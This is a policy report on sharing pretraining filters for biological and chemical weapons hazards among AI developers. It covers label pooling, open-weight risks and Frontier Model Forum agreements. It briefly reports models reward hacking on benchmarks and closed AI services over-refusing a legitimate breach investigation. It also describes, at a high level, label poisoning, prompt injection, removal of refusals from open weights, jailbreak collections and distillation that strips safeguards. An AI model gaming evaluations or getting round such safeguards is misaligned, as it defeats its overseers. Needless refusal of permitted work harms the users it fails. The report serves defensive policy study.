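Pooling labels fills a gap if at least one contributor has examples of the missing subject, but it doesn't help with subjects that no contributor thought of. If one developer has good chemical examples and another has good biological ones, a classifier trained on both should cover more than either developer's own. It may do so without removing more harmless text, especially if the pool includes harmless documents that contributors' filters have wrongly flagged.

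Combining classifiers lets each developer keep its labels in-house. The documents on which the classifiers disagree are also worth expert review, since at least one classifier must be wrong about each. But comparing classifiers can't reveal hazardous documents that all of them miss, because they agree on those documents just as they do on harmless ones.

A shared test set can reveal an error that all the filters make, as long as the people who compile it don't use the filters to decide what is hazardous. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports a similar problem with exam questions. All 37 language models it tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000, and on one of those they all chose the same wrong answer. Without an answer key, their agreement would have looked like strong evidence that the answer was right.

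Relying only on language models to label the test set for hazard filters is risky. Kim and colleagues found that when a model graded other models' answers, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted mistakes it shared with them. Test labels from a language model could overstate the filters' accuracy in the same way.

Experts also cannot rely on reading a random sample of what a filter lets through. In the illustration above, one filter leaves 100,000 hazardous documents among 989 million, so an expert would have to read nearly 10,000 documents, on average, to find a hazardous one. After a second independent filter, the expert would have to read about 98,000. Experts therefore have to search for hazardous documents deliberately, using their knowledge of the field. Because this is slow, a good test set is one of the things most worth sharing.

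The results should also be broken down by subject, since a high average can hide a complete failure on one topic. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends this for safeguards in general, proposing that companies report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, along with false positive rates on harmless prompts.

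### If every model has the same gaps

The most general objection to a common filter is that it gives every model the same gaps. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes how a shared algorithm, even one that is more accurate on individual cases, can fail for all its users at once under unfavorable conditions. Sharing only the labels wouldn't avoid this problem. In tests on fairness benchmarks, Bommasani's *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that sharing training data reliably made different systems' outcomes more alike.

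Much of this literature concerns hiring and lending, where the person harmed is someone every employer or lender rejects. Separate algorithms help that person, who needs only one acceptance, but separate hazard filters can help an attacker who can choose between models and needs only one that learned the hazardous text. If five developers each run a filter with 90% recall and the filters' errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that a given hazardous document gets past at least one of them. If all five use the same filter, the chance is 10%, but a document that gets past it reaches all five models.

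Separate filters make gaps easier to notice, because one model may stand out for having information that the others lack. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, suggest keeping some of the benefits of variety by packaging many algorithms into one "ensemble", which they argue can do at least as well as using the algorithms separately, and often better. This works for filters only while developers keep building their own, and a good shared filter gives them less reason to. Sharing a test set but keeping separate filters avoids that problem, though it saves less money.

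The objection is more serious for harmless text. If five developers share the filter in the illustration, all five models lose the same 9.99 million harmless documents. A vaccine researcher whose subject those documents cover would find the same gap in all five. If the developers used separate filters with fully independent errors, hardly any harmless document would be missing from every model.

Separate filters would still share some losses. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Independent choices would have left out fewer than 1%.

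Developers can limit how much ordinary biology and medicine they filter out by sharing a classifier's scores and letting each recipient set its own threshold. They can also put harmless science back, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their more selective version. They replaced removed documents with others that the blocklist had caught but the classifier had cleared, to keep the proportion of scientific text in the corpus similar. The shared test set should include plenty of ordinary biology and medicine, so that developers can see what they would lose before they train a model.

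### Disputed and poisoned labels

Developers don't agree on what is hazardous. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares guard models on public safety benchmarks and finds that both the models and the benchmarks follow inconsistent policies.

Merging labels from different sources takes work. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined parts of nine safety datasets. Some used different names for similar harms, and others labeled text only as safe or unsafe. Translating the old labels directly into a common scheme introduced mismatches and noise, so three language models from different companies relabeled everything, and human annotators settled the disagreements. This method can miss a mistake that all three models make, because people review only the labels on which the models disagree.

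Agreement should be easier on weapons than on the whole range of online harms. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework for governing certain biological data the way institutions handle sensitive health records. But the framework covers biological data, and web text about biology is harder to sort. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that precise boundaries usually leave grey areas around knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, and they avoided the problem by adopting WMDP's existing definition.

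A pool of hazard labels could record each contributor's judgement and reasons, and let recipients decide how to treat disputed documents. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* takes a similar approach by introducing a "Controversial" label for texts that reasonable policies could classify differently. When the researchers counted these texts as unsafe, their results better matched one benchmark's stricter policy.

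Bad labels are a greater danger because every recipient inherits them. Even the best token classifier that Rathi and Radford trained disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time. The extra errors that greatly weakened their filter were random. A malicious contributor or an intruder could instead concentrate errors on one subject, where they would hardly change the average score. None of the filtering experiments described here tested deliberate poisoning.

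The pool could guard against poisoned labels by recording who supplied each label, having a second expert check a sample, and training the classifier with and without each contributor's data to see what changes. Someone independent of the contributors should control the test set, since a poisoner who could also alter the test set might hide the damage. Once the pool finds a bad label, it can correct the label for everyone, but this doesn't fix models that developers have already trained.

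### Who would contribute?

Each developer would gain most by using the others' labels and keeping its own private. No one has measured how often developers would do this with hazard filters, but Biderman's remarks in Fortune about competition and copyright suggest that companies would be reluctant to contribute. A company could also meet a quota for shared labels with examples that every filter already catches, and keep the difficult ones for itself.

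Admitting only those who contribute, the usual remedy for free-riding, would defeat part of the pool's purpose, because the developers with the least to offer may be the ones whose models most need protection. Contributors also have a reason to tolerate some free-riding, since a disaster involving a rival's model could bring public anger and new regulation on the whole industry. A pool could let any responsible developer test its filter or submit text for scoring, but reserve the labels for members that contribute documents, expert time or money. It could also credit members according to how many errors their examples expose in other members' filters, to encourage them to share difficult cases.

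## Why do smaller open-weight developers depend on shared tools?

Small teams that publish their models' weights may benefit most from a shared pool of tools, though they are among the developers with the least to contribute. Publishing the weights removes most ways of protecting a model after release, so more depends on what the model learned in training. A small team can rarely build and test a good filter alone.

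### What a developer gives up with the weights

The developer of a closed model can combine refusals with screening, monitoring and bans. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper, a co-lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, says that using all these layers can make a closed model very secure against misuse, though not perfectly. If a large AI-enabled terrorist attack happens, he expects it to involve either a poorly protected closed model or an open-weight one.

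Developers can't enforce these safeguards once a model has been downloaded. Someone who runs the model on a private computer sends nothing to the developer, so the developer can't monitor requests or close an account. The user can also switch off any classifier and remove the model's refusals. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, this takes little expertise or money, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, already hosts thousands of versions without their safeguards. A developer who discovers a problem can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

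The remaining safeguards are those built in during training. Refusals are a weak one. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes the current safeguards of open-weight models as trivial to subvert. A pretraining filter leaves less knowledge for the user to unlock, although studies disagree widely about how much further training would restore the missing knowledge.

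The stakes are also rising as open-weight models catch up with closed ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

### How well protected are open-weight models now?

One of those two models was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so its results apply to the model that any user with enough hardware could run.

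CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on flaws in a browser component, with no stated bad intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't measure whether the answers were correct.

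SaferAI, a safety non-profit, got a starker result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. The GLM-5.2 result is compatible with CAISI's if SaferAI's tasks were technical exercises with no openly malicious purpose, since GLM-5.2 accepted that kind of work from CAISI too. SaferAI also found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, so GLM-5.2 evidently had knowledge worth protecting.

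Part of the gap arises because CAISI tested the American models with their developers' classifiers switched on, as the public receives them, while GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards in its weights. CAISI did not modify those weights, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because a user can remove the refusals. Neither evaluation shows whether Z.ai filtered its training data, since a model can refuse to give information it learned, or comply but answer incorrectly.

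The AI safety start-up Gray Swan has published a broader comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to iAfrica, its 17 benchmarks mostly test how models behave as agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). One tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time against NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, compared with 2.3% against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. Another benchmark tests reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. Open-weight models from NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models, Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), also did badly.

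A hazard filter would do little to improve any of those scores, because they measure conduct rather than knowledge of weapons. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which is more relevant because the developer of an open-weight model can't notice or interrupt that pressure.

Other comparisons show a less clear divide between open and closed models. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) gives developers a combined score for CBRN, cyber, manipulation and loss of control. Z.ai scores 59.3, above Google's 50.9 and almost level with xAI's 59.6, while DeepSeek (31.6) and Mistral (17.9) come last. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* finds open and closed models broadly similar in safety, except that open-weight models score notably lower on biological risks, which is also the area where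 the evidence for filtering is strongest.

Z.ai is not a small developer. CAISI gives its 2025 revenue as $105 million and its market value in July 2026 as about $65 billion, so it could afford its own filter. Its GLM-5.2 model is therefore weak evidence that a lack of money keeps developers from filtering, though it is good evidence of what an open-weight release can make publicly available.

### The costs of running, building and checking a filter

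Many small teams can afford to run a finished filter. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their corpus in about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, that would cost about $6,000 to $9,000. The blocklist runs on ordinary processors, so a team could spend less by using it alone if it accepted losing more harmless text.

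A small classifier that someone else has already trained can save a developer much of the cost of prompting a general-purpose language model to judge the documents. If they are of average length, the roughly 34 million documents that O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught contain about 42 billion tokens. Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* puts the price of Chinese models at as little as 18 cents per million tokens and that of comparable American ones at about $4. At those prices, reading the flagged documents once would cost about $7,600 to $168,000, and reading the whole corpus would cost about $90,000 to $2 million.

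Building that classifier requires judgements that few small teams can make. These teams seldom employ a weapons expert, let alone one with a security clearance who could check a definition against classified knowledge. They may also need a lawyer to advise on whether they can store hazardous papers or send them to a colleague abroad. Even EleutherAI, which is experienced for a non-profit developer, had help building its filter, which covers only biology. *Deep Ignorance* lists UK AISI as an affiliation for seven of its ten authors, and the expert-chosen examples came from WMDP.

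Checking the filter may be the hardest part to afford. The most direct check is to compare a model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. To leave enough computing time for this, they stopped training once their models could reach 50% on the public WMDP biology test, and accepted that the models wouldn't compete with others of their size. A team that can pay for only one training run, and has users waiting for the result, can't do the same. It could compare two much smaller models, but the results might not hold at full size.

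A shared classifier saves a small team most of the work of building a filter, but much less of the work of checking it. The team would also need a labelled test set to measure recall on suitable text before starting its only training run. Results from another developer's paired runs would help too, if that developer used similar text.

### What a small team can obtain today

The *Deep Ignorance* release comes closest to a ready-made filter. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering and evaluation code, models trained with and without filtering, and the text mixes used in both phases of training. They say the method can extend to other hazards, but a developer would have to find its own chemical or nuclear examples.

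The filtered models are more useful for research than as the basis of a product because they are small and have not been formally trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's filtered open-weight model from 2025 gives developers a more practical base, though the company disclosed little about its filtering.

Open safety classifiers are easier to find. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard all screen conversations. Mistral has added Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral claims, according to The Next Web, that it matches models seven times its size. A developer could use Shieldstral to check web pages against a rule about weapons-relevant biology, but would need an expert to write the rule and a labelled sample to measure how much the classifier misses in long scientific documents.

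The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched on 27 July 2026, supplies a different kind of protection. Its more than 30 members include Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and SpaceX. Google and OpenAI signed an open letter in support of open-weight models but stayed out of the alliance, and Anthropic joined neither effort, as Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, recounts. The members share open tools for AI safety and cybersecurity:

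- NVIDIA contributed NOOA, a framework for testing and controlling agents.
- Microsoft offers MDASH, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as a system that directs several AI agents to find and discuss software bugs.
- Hugging Face contributed Safetensors, a safe format for storing model weights.
- HPE contributed SPIFFE/SPIRE, which deals with identity in computer networks.
- IBM and Red Hat work on verifying that nobody has tampered with software updates.

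All of these help an organisation that runs models or defends its systems, but they don't help it decide which documents to leave out of a training corpus. Safetensors, for instance, makes a model file safer to open without changing the information stored in the model. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* presents guidelines the alliance has since proposed, which also concern cybersecurity.

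A pretraining filter would still fit the alliance's stated purpose. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) says the alliance aims to make open models safer to build as well as to deploy. The alliance's commitment to open tools suits filtering code and written definitions, but not hazard labels, which would have to stay private.

| Tool | Access | Hazards covered | What it can screen or replace |
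|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* filtering code | Public | Biology; adaptable with new examples | Pretraining data |
| WMDP biology papers | On registration | Biology | Source material for a filter |
| *Deep Ignorance* filtered models | Public | Biology | Replace a team's own pretraining, mainly for research |
| OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model | Public | Mainly biology | Replaces a team's own pretraining |
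| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard | Public weights | General harmful content | Prompts and outputs |
| Shieldstral | Public weights | Whatever the user's rules describe | Text and images; unproven on pretraining data |
| Open Secure AI Alliance tools | Open | Mainly cyber attacks and failures of agents | Agents, software and model files |

A tool's licence determines what developers may do with it, even when the tool is public. GLM-5.2 was released under the MIT License. According to Straight Arrow, this licence allows unrestricted commercial use without registration. Other licences can limit commercial use or forbid particular applications. A dataset's terms can also differ from those of the code released with it. A small team has to check each item separately, and a mistake is expensive to correct after pretraining.

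### A public classifier, a gated one or a filtered base model

A small team could download a public classifier, apply for access to a restricted one, or build on a base model whose training data another developer has already filtered.

A public classifier is the most convenient option for a small developer, which can use it without applying for access, sharing its corpus, or meeting a nationality requirement. But malicious users could also use it to find dangerous text, so a responsible maker might train the public version only on less sensitive examples. That version might miss some of the text that is actually dangerous.

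A classifier shared only with approved users could be trained on better labels, because its maker knows who is using it. But applying for access takes time, and the conditions might include secure storage, named staff and a signed agreement. A volunteer project with members in several countries may have no legal entity that can sign one.

Hosted scoring would avoid the need for secure storage. The 42 billion tokens in the earlier example amount to less than 200 gigabytes of plain text, which is small enough to send easily. Commercial developers would hesitate to show a host their data, but a project that already publishes its corpus would not have this concern. Hosted scoring may therefore suit fully open developers better than the large companies. Many open-weight developers, however, do not publish their corpus. As Shivam notes, releasing weights is narrower than open source, which would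 also require access to the training data and the full training method.

A filtered base model suits teams that don't pretrain their own. The industry's open letter lists, as an advantage of open weights, that smaller companies can avoid the cost of training from scratch. These companies take a finished model and train it further for their own purposes. If that model has already learned hazardous material, it is too late to filter the pretraining data, and the company has to rely on unlearning, which has its own weaknesses.

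A team that builds on a filtered model inherits the maker's policy and mistakes, as it would with a shared classifier, and can't inspect either unless the maker publishes enough detail. The team also has to check any data it uses for further training. A company that trains a filtered model on virology papers to make an assistant for hospital laboratories could unintentionally restore some of the missing knowledge.

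For a team that adapts existing models, the best choice is a filtered base model, if a capable one exists. A team that pretrains on public English text could start with a public classifier for biology. A gated service seems more realistic for chemical and nuclear hazards, because public labelled material is scarcer and mistakes in sharing could be worse.

### Would open-weight developers use a shared filter?

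These developers say much more publicly about cybersecurity than about training data. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, NVIDIA argues that safety depends on the whole system around a model, including permissions, logs and evaluation, not just on whether the weights are open. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes the alliance's description of open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, similarly argues in The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls that overstated because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as attackers, who can change tactics in a week.

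Z.ai warned that its model GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, and that Z.ai then released the weights under an MIT licence. A delay gives defenders time to prepare, but the developer still has no control over the model once the weights are out.

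EleutherAI is the clearest exception to this emphasis on cyber, since *Deep Ignorance* presents filtering as a promising layer of defence for open-weight models.

Developers may decline a filter because they fear making their model worse. The small experiments found little or no general loss, but a model could still lose useful knowledge of biology. A drug company might notice that immediately, but companies that choose a model on price for ordinary business tasks are unlikely to notice a gap in virology. Straight Arrow reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase run Chinese open-weight models in production, and that such models cost 60–90% less to run than American alternatives.

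The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 gave developers another reason to be wary of restrictions. Closed AI services blocked parts of the company's investigation because they couldn't distinguish it from an attack. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The case is evidence against crude refusals, and perhaps against filtering cyber knowledge, but a filter for weapons-relevant biology wouldn't have hindered the investigation.

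Developers also have some reasons to adopt a filter. American officials have debated restricting open-weight models, and a developer that can document what it removed can answer them better than one that can only argue for openness. Organisations that host a model themselves could ask for the same evidence. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, says these organisations want reasonable alignment built in by default. Official pressure is weak so far, since the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk reportedly don't cover open models.

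Gated access would exclude some of the developers whose models matter most. GLM-5.2, probably the strongest open-weight model at its release, came from a Chinese company while the American government was debating whether to bar its own firms from using Chinese models altogether. The operators of a pool in the United States are unlikely to give such a company labelled examples of weapons-relevant text, and may have good security reasons to refuse. Pressure from the Chinese government may not make up for this, because Chinese rules, as Stanford's Graham Webster notes in The Next Web, focus on political content and social stability more than on catastrophic misuse. Written definitions and advice on testing could be easier to share with Chinese developers than labelled examples.

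One person can also undo a filter after release and share the altered model. Others can then download it without repeating the computing needed to restore the knowledge, just as they can already download models with refusals removed. Tamper resistance therefore protects the public less than the computing needed for a single attack suggests, unless the attack takes more computing than anyone willing to share the result has. Hosting sites could remove such copies, but they couldn't delete the ones on private computers.

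Filtering a model prevents less harm when attackers can use an equally capable unfiltered one, even if nobody tampers with the filtered model. A small team whose model is weaker than GLM-5.2 prevents little harm by filtering it, because an attacker can use GLM-5.2 instead. Some attackers don't need an open-weight model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models are closed, so their developers can at least repair those weaknesses.

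This objection is strongest for small developers and weakest for whoever is about to release the most capable open-weight model, and it weakens with time. If the leading open-weight developers begin filtering, the unfiltered models already in circulation will gradually fall behind. Small teams will later be able to train models as capable as today's leaders. An attacker who wants a newer unfiltered model may turn to theirs.

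## What do frontier developers already share with each other?

Frontier developers already exchange sensitive safety findings, including collections of jailbreaks, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). None of the exchanges they have publicly described involves a pretraining filter. The FMF members' agreement would probably allow them to share some parts of a filter, but it mostly concerns attacks on models and dangerous abilities that models already have.

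### The 2025 agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In June 2026, the FMF's executive director named only those six members in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The members fund the FMF through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it (Frontier Model Forum, *Our mission*).

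In March 2025 all member firms of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed a voluntary agreement to share certain kinds of safety information with one another. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the FMF had spent the previous year defining the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers. It had also tested the idea on material that members were publishing anyway, by notifying researchers at other firms about jailbreaks Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's threat reports.

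The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** could make a model unsafe or stop it working as intended. The FMF's examples include jailbreaks, data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) and other attempts to get round safeguards.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. Members can share information about who might be responsible, how an attack works and what technical traces it leaves.
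- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop CBRN weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) restricts how members may use the information they receive. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, each worded to limit it to safety or security: detecting threats, developing models safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring systems for misuse, and repairing weaknesses in a company's own systems. These limits should reassure a company that fears a rival will use its findings to build a more capable product, although the FMF's public descriptions don't explain how anyone would detect a breach.

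### Would the agreement cover a filter?

To share part of a filter under the agreement, a member would need to show that the part relates to one of the three categories and that the recipient has a permitted use for it. The FMF's public summaries give a fairly good idea of what would qualify, though the agreement's full wording could change what qualifies in borderline cases.

A model's hazardous ability clearly qualifies as a capability of concern. If one developer found that its new model could help with a particular step in making a weapon, it could warn the others without having to share any hazardous documents, and they could check whether their filters covered the subject.

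An error report probably qualifies too. If a filter misses a whole topic, the model learns material its developer meant to exclude, which is a weakness in the ordinary sense. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) also recommends voluntary channels for near-misses and early warning signs that are too minor for a formal incident report to a government. An unexploited gap in a filter is much like a near-miss. A warning about poisoned hazard labels would fit even better, since data poisoning is one of the FMF's examples.

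It is less clear whether members can share labelled text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions sharing "information and artifacts" related to jailbreaks and similar flaws, but only "information about" dangerous capabilities. On a strict reading, a member could share a working jailbreak but not a set of papers from which a model could learn about a weapon. However, the *Progress Update* is only giving examples. The May brief requires only that shared information relate to one of the categories, and expert-labelled papers on weapons-relevant biology surely relate to CBRN capabilities.

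It is also unclear whether the permitted uses cover filtering. "Safe Development of Models" covers safety-specific development practices, and filtering is one. But the FMF's example is making synthetic data for fine-tuning, which adds text late in training, whereas a filter removes text before training starts. "Safeguards" covers defences against known methods of attack, but a filter doesn't respond to any particular method. "Monitoring and Detection Systems" covers detecting possible misuse. A member could therefore more easily justify using hazard labels to train a classifier that screens conversations than to clean its training data.

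| Part of a filter | Closest category | Closest permitted use | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a hazardous ability | Capabilities of concern | Model evaluations | Clear |
| Written definition | Capabilities of concern | Safety guidance | Probable |
| Error report | Vulnerabilities | Safe development | Probable |
| Shared test set | Capabilities of concern | Model evaluations | Probable |
| Labelled text | Capabilities of concern | Safe development | Unclear |
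| Classifier weights | None obvious | Safe development | Unclear |
| Hosted scoring | None obvious | Safe development | Unclear |
| Filtered corpus | None obvious | None obvious | Poor |

Hosted scoring is awkward because the sensitive material includes the recipient's own corpus, which isn't safety information. A filtered corpus fits worst because a company would use it mainly to teach a model ordinary knowledge and skills.

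The members could settle these doubts by adding filter materials to the agreement, and the Frontier Model Forum intends to refine its information sharing over time. So the agreement's unclear wording is probably a smaller obstacle than the companies' reasons for keeping the material private.

### What members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 update that members had shared information that the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

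The jailbreak repositories are an encouraging precedent because, like hazard labels, they would be useful to an attacker. But they are easier to share. Once a company has blocked a jailbreak, a stolen description of it does less damage, whereas a paper about a pathogen remains just as informative. A list of jailbreaks also reveals little about a company's training text. And the recipient can use a jailbreak report immediately to protect a product already on sale, while a better filter helps only with the next model the recipient trains.

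The FMF has also used the agreement to develop practice documents and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts in biology and cyber security. Dual-use prompts are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. These datasets are the closest thing to shared hazard labels that the FMF has described, because anyone who builds one has to decide which requests are dangerous.

These requests would still be a poor substitute for labelled documents. A request is usually short and asks a chatbot for something, while a filter has to judge long papers and web pages that weren't written for a chatbot. A company could have a language model turn the requests into artificial documents, but artificial test documents misled Chen and colleagues.

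The Frontier Model Forum says its first year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms. It gives no figures and describes no particular improvement, so outsiders can't check the claim. FAR.AI's tests suggest that signing the agreement doesn't bring companies to the same level of protection. Google signed it, but its Gemini 3.1 Pro was much easier to jailbreak than the models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

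### Plans for new participants and more sensitive tools

In February 2026 the FMF planned to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It also wanted to develop and share materials that would help the wider field but are too hazardous to publish. In May it said it was working to use its infrastructure to "develop, host and distribute" more safety tools. A hazard classifier would fit that description well, and the FMF could hold one, though it has announced no plan to do so.

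Little progress was visible by the autumn, though a pilot could have begun without an announcement. Meserole told Congress in June that all members were party to the agreement, but mentioned no outside participants. A 10 September copy of the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists new briefs on evaluating models in several languages and on AI agents that use biological tools. It does not list any announcement of a new participant, any title about pretraining filters, or the dual-use prompt resources, which the Forum had hoped to say more about during the year.

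Even if the expansion goes ahead, starting with frontier companies would leave out most of the small developers that need help. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a full member must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, have a safety process that can delay or suspend a release, support outside research, and commit to at least three years of financial support. A non-profit such as EleutherAI would struggle to qualify. The FMF may ask less of companies that join only the sharing agreement, but it has not published separate criteria for them.

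For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a developer can meet the capability requirement without having the best model. Z.ai could perhaps meet it, since its GLM-5.2 was only months behind the leading closed models on cyber abilities. Z.ai would still have to satisfy the safety criteria, and American members might object for legal or political reasons. xAI is a more obvious candidate, as it is not a member and its Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's tests.

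### Who should see what?

A pool of filter materials would need rules about who may see which parts. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted similar rules for information from biological safety tests. Its March 2025 brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, sorts this information into three tiers. Under the brief, evaluators should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't create an information hazard or draw attention to a way of causing harm.

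Tier 1 is for the public and includes the research question, the general method, the main results and the study's limitations. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and researchers, and includes detailed methods and analysis and fully specified threat models. Tier 3 is for the few parties that need the information to deal with the risk, such as the model's developer or a national security agency. It includes specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets. An item's tier can change depending on the results. For instance, a developer would normally name the model it tested, but should withhold the name if the test exposed a weakness that could seriously increase biological risk.

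Under similar rules for filters, a developer could publish its overall error rates and a general definition of what it removes. Trusted networks could see error rates by topic and a more detailed definition. Hazardous documents that the filter missed would stay in Tier 3.

Hazard labels would probably belong there too. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping private the specific training data that makes a model better at a biology benchmark, because disclosing it could enable misuse, reveal commercial secrets and attract attention. O'Brien and colleagues used expert-chosen examples of exactly this sort both to build the filter and to attack a filtered model.

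The brief normally puts private datasets in Tier 3, but a footnote makes an exception for evaluation datasets, suggesting that evaluators consider sharing them through trusted networks such as the FMF. The brief therefore gives developers a clearer way to share a test set for filters than a set of training labels. Another footnote suggests that developers may want to disclose publicly that they excluded certain data, such as virology data, which would at least let outsiders know which developers filter.

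The rule for sharing vulnerabilities would need to change for filters. An evaluator may share a vulnerability more widely after the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. But a developer can't fix a filter's mistakes in a model it has already trained, so a list of what the filter missed could still help an attacker years later.

Some experts also want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Developers use filters to support this kind of claim. A reviewer can't assess it properly without detailed results and perhaps the test documents, so a few independent reviewers may need access to material that other developers shouldn't see.

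### Other cooperation in 2026

In April 2026 news emerged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the FMF to exchange information about adversarial distillation, in which one company trains a model on another's outputs without permission. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while the other two companies and the FMF declined to comment. People familiar with the exchange said uncertainty about competition law limited it.

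This shows that rivals will cooperate quickly against a common commercial threat. US officials reportedly estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit. The companies can also describe suspicious customers without revealing much about how they train their models. Sharing hazard filters reveals more about training and offers no comparable commercial benefit.

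But copying gives developers another reason to filter. Meserole warns that distillation, which trains a copy on the original model's answers, transfers the model's abilities without its safeguards. A filter's effect should survive distillation better than refusals do, because the copy can't learn hazardous information from the original's answers if the original lacks it.

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were discussing broader cooperation through a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms use to regulate themselves. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies had been talking about safety for several weeks and didn't need an exemption from competition law to do so. The idea for the body came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had called in July for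 an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he expected most of the money to come from industry.

The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to establish it failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They then decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by early 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but had not independently verified the plan. The body's enforcement powers were still undecided.

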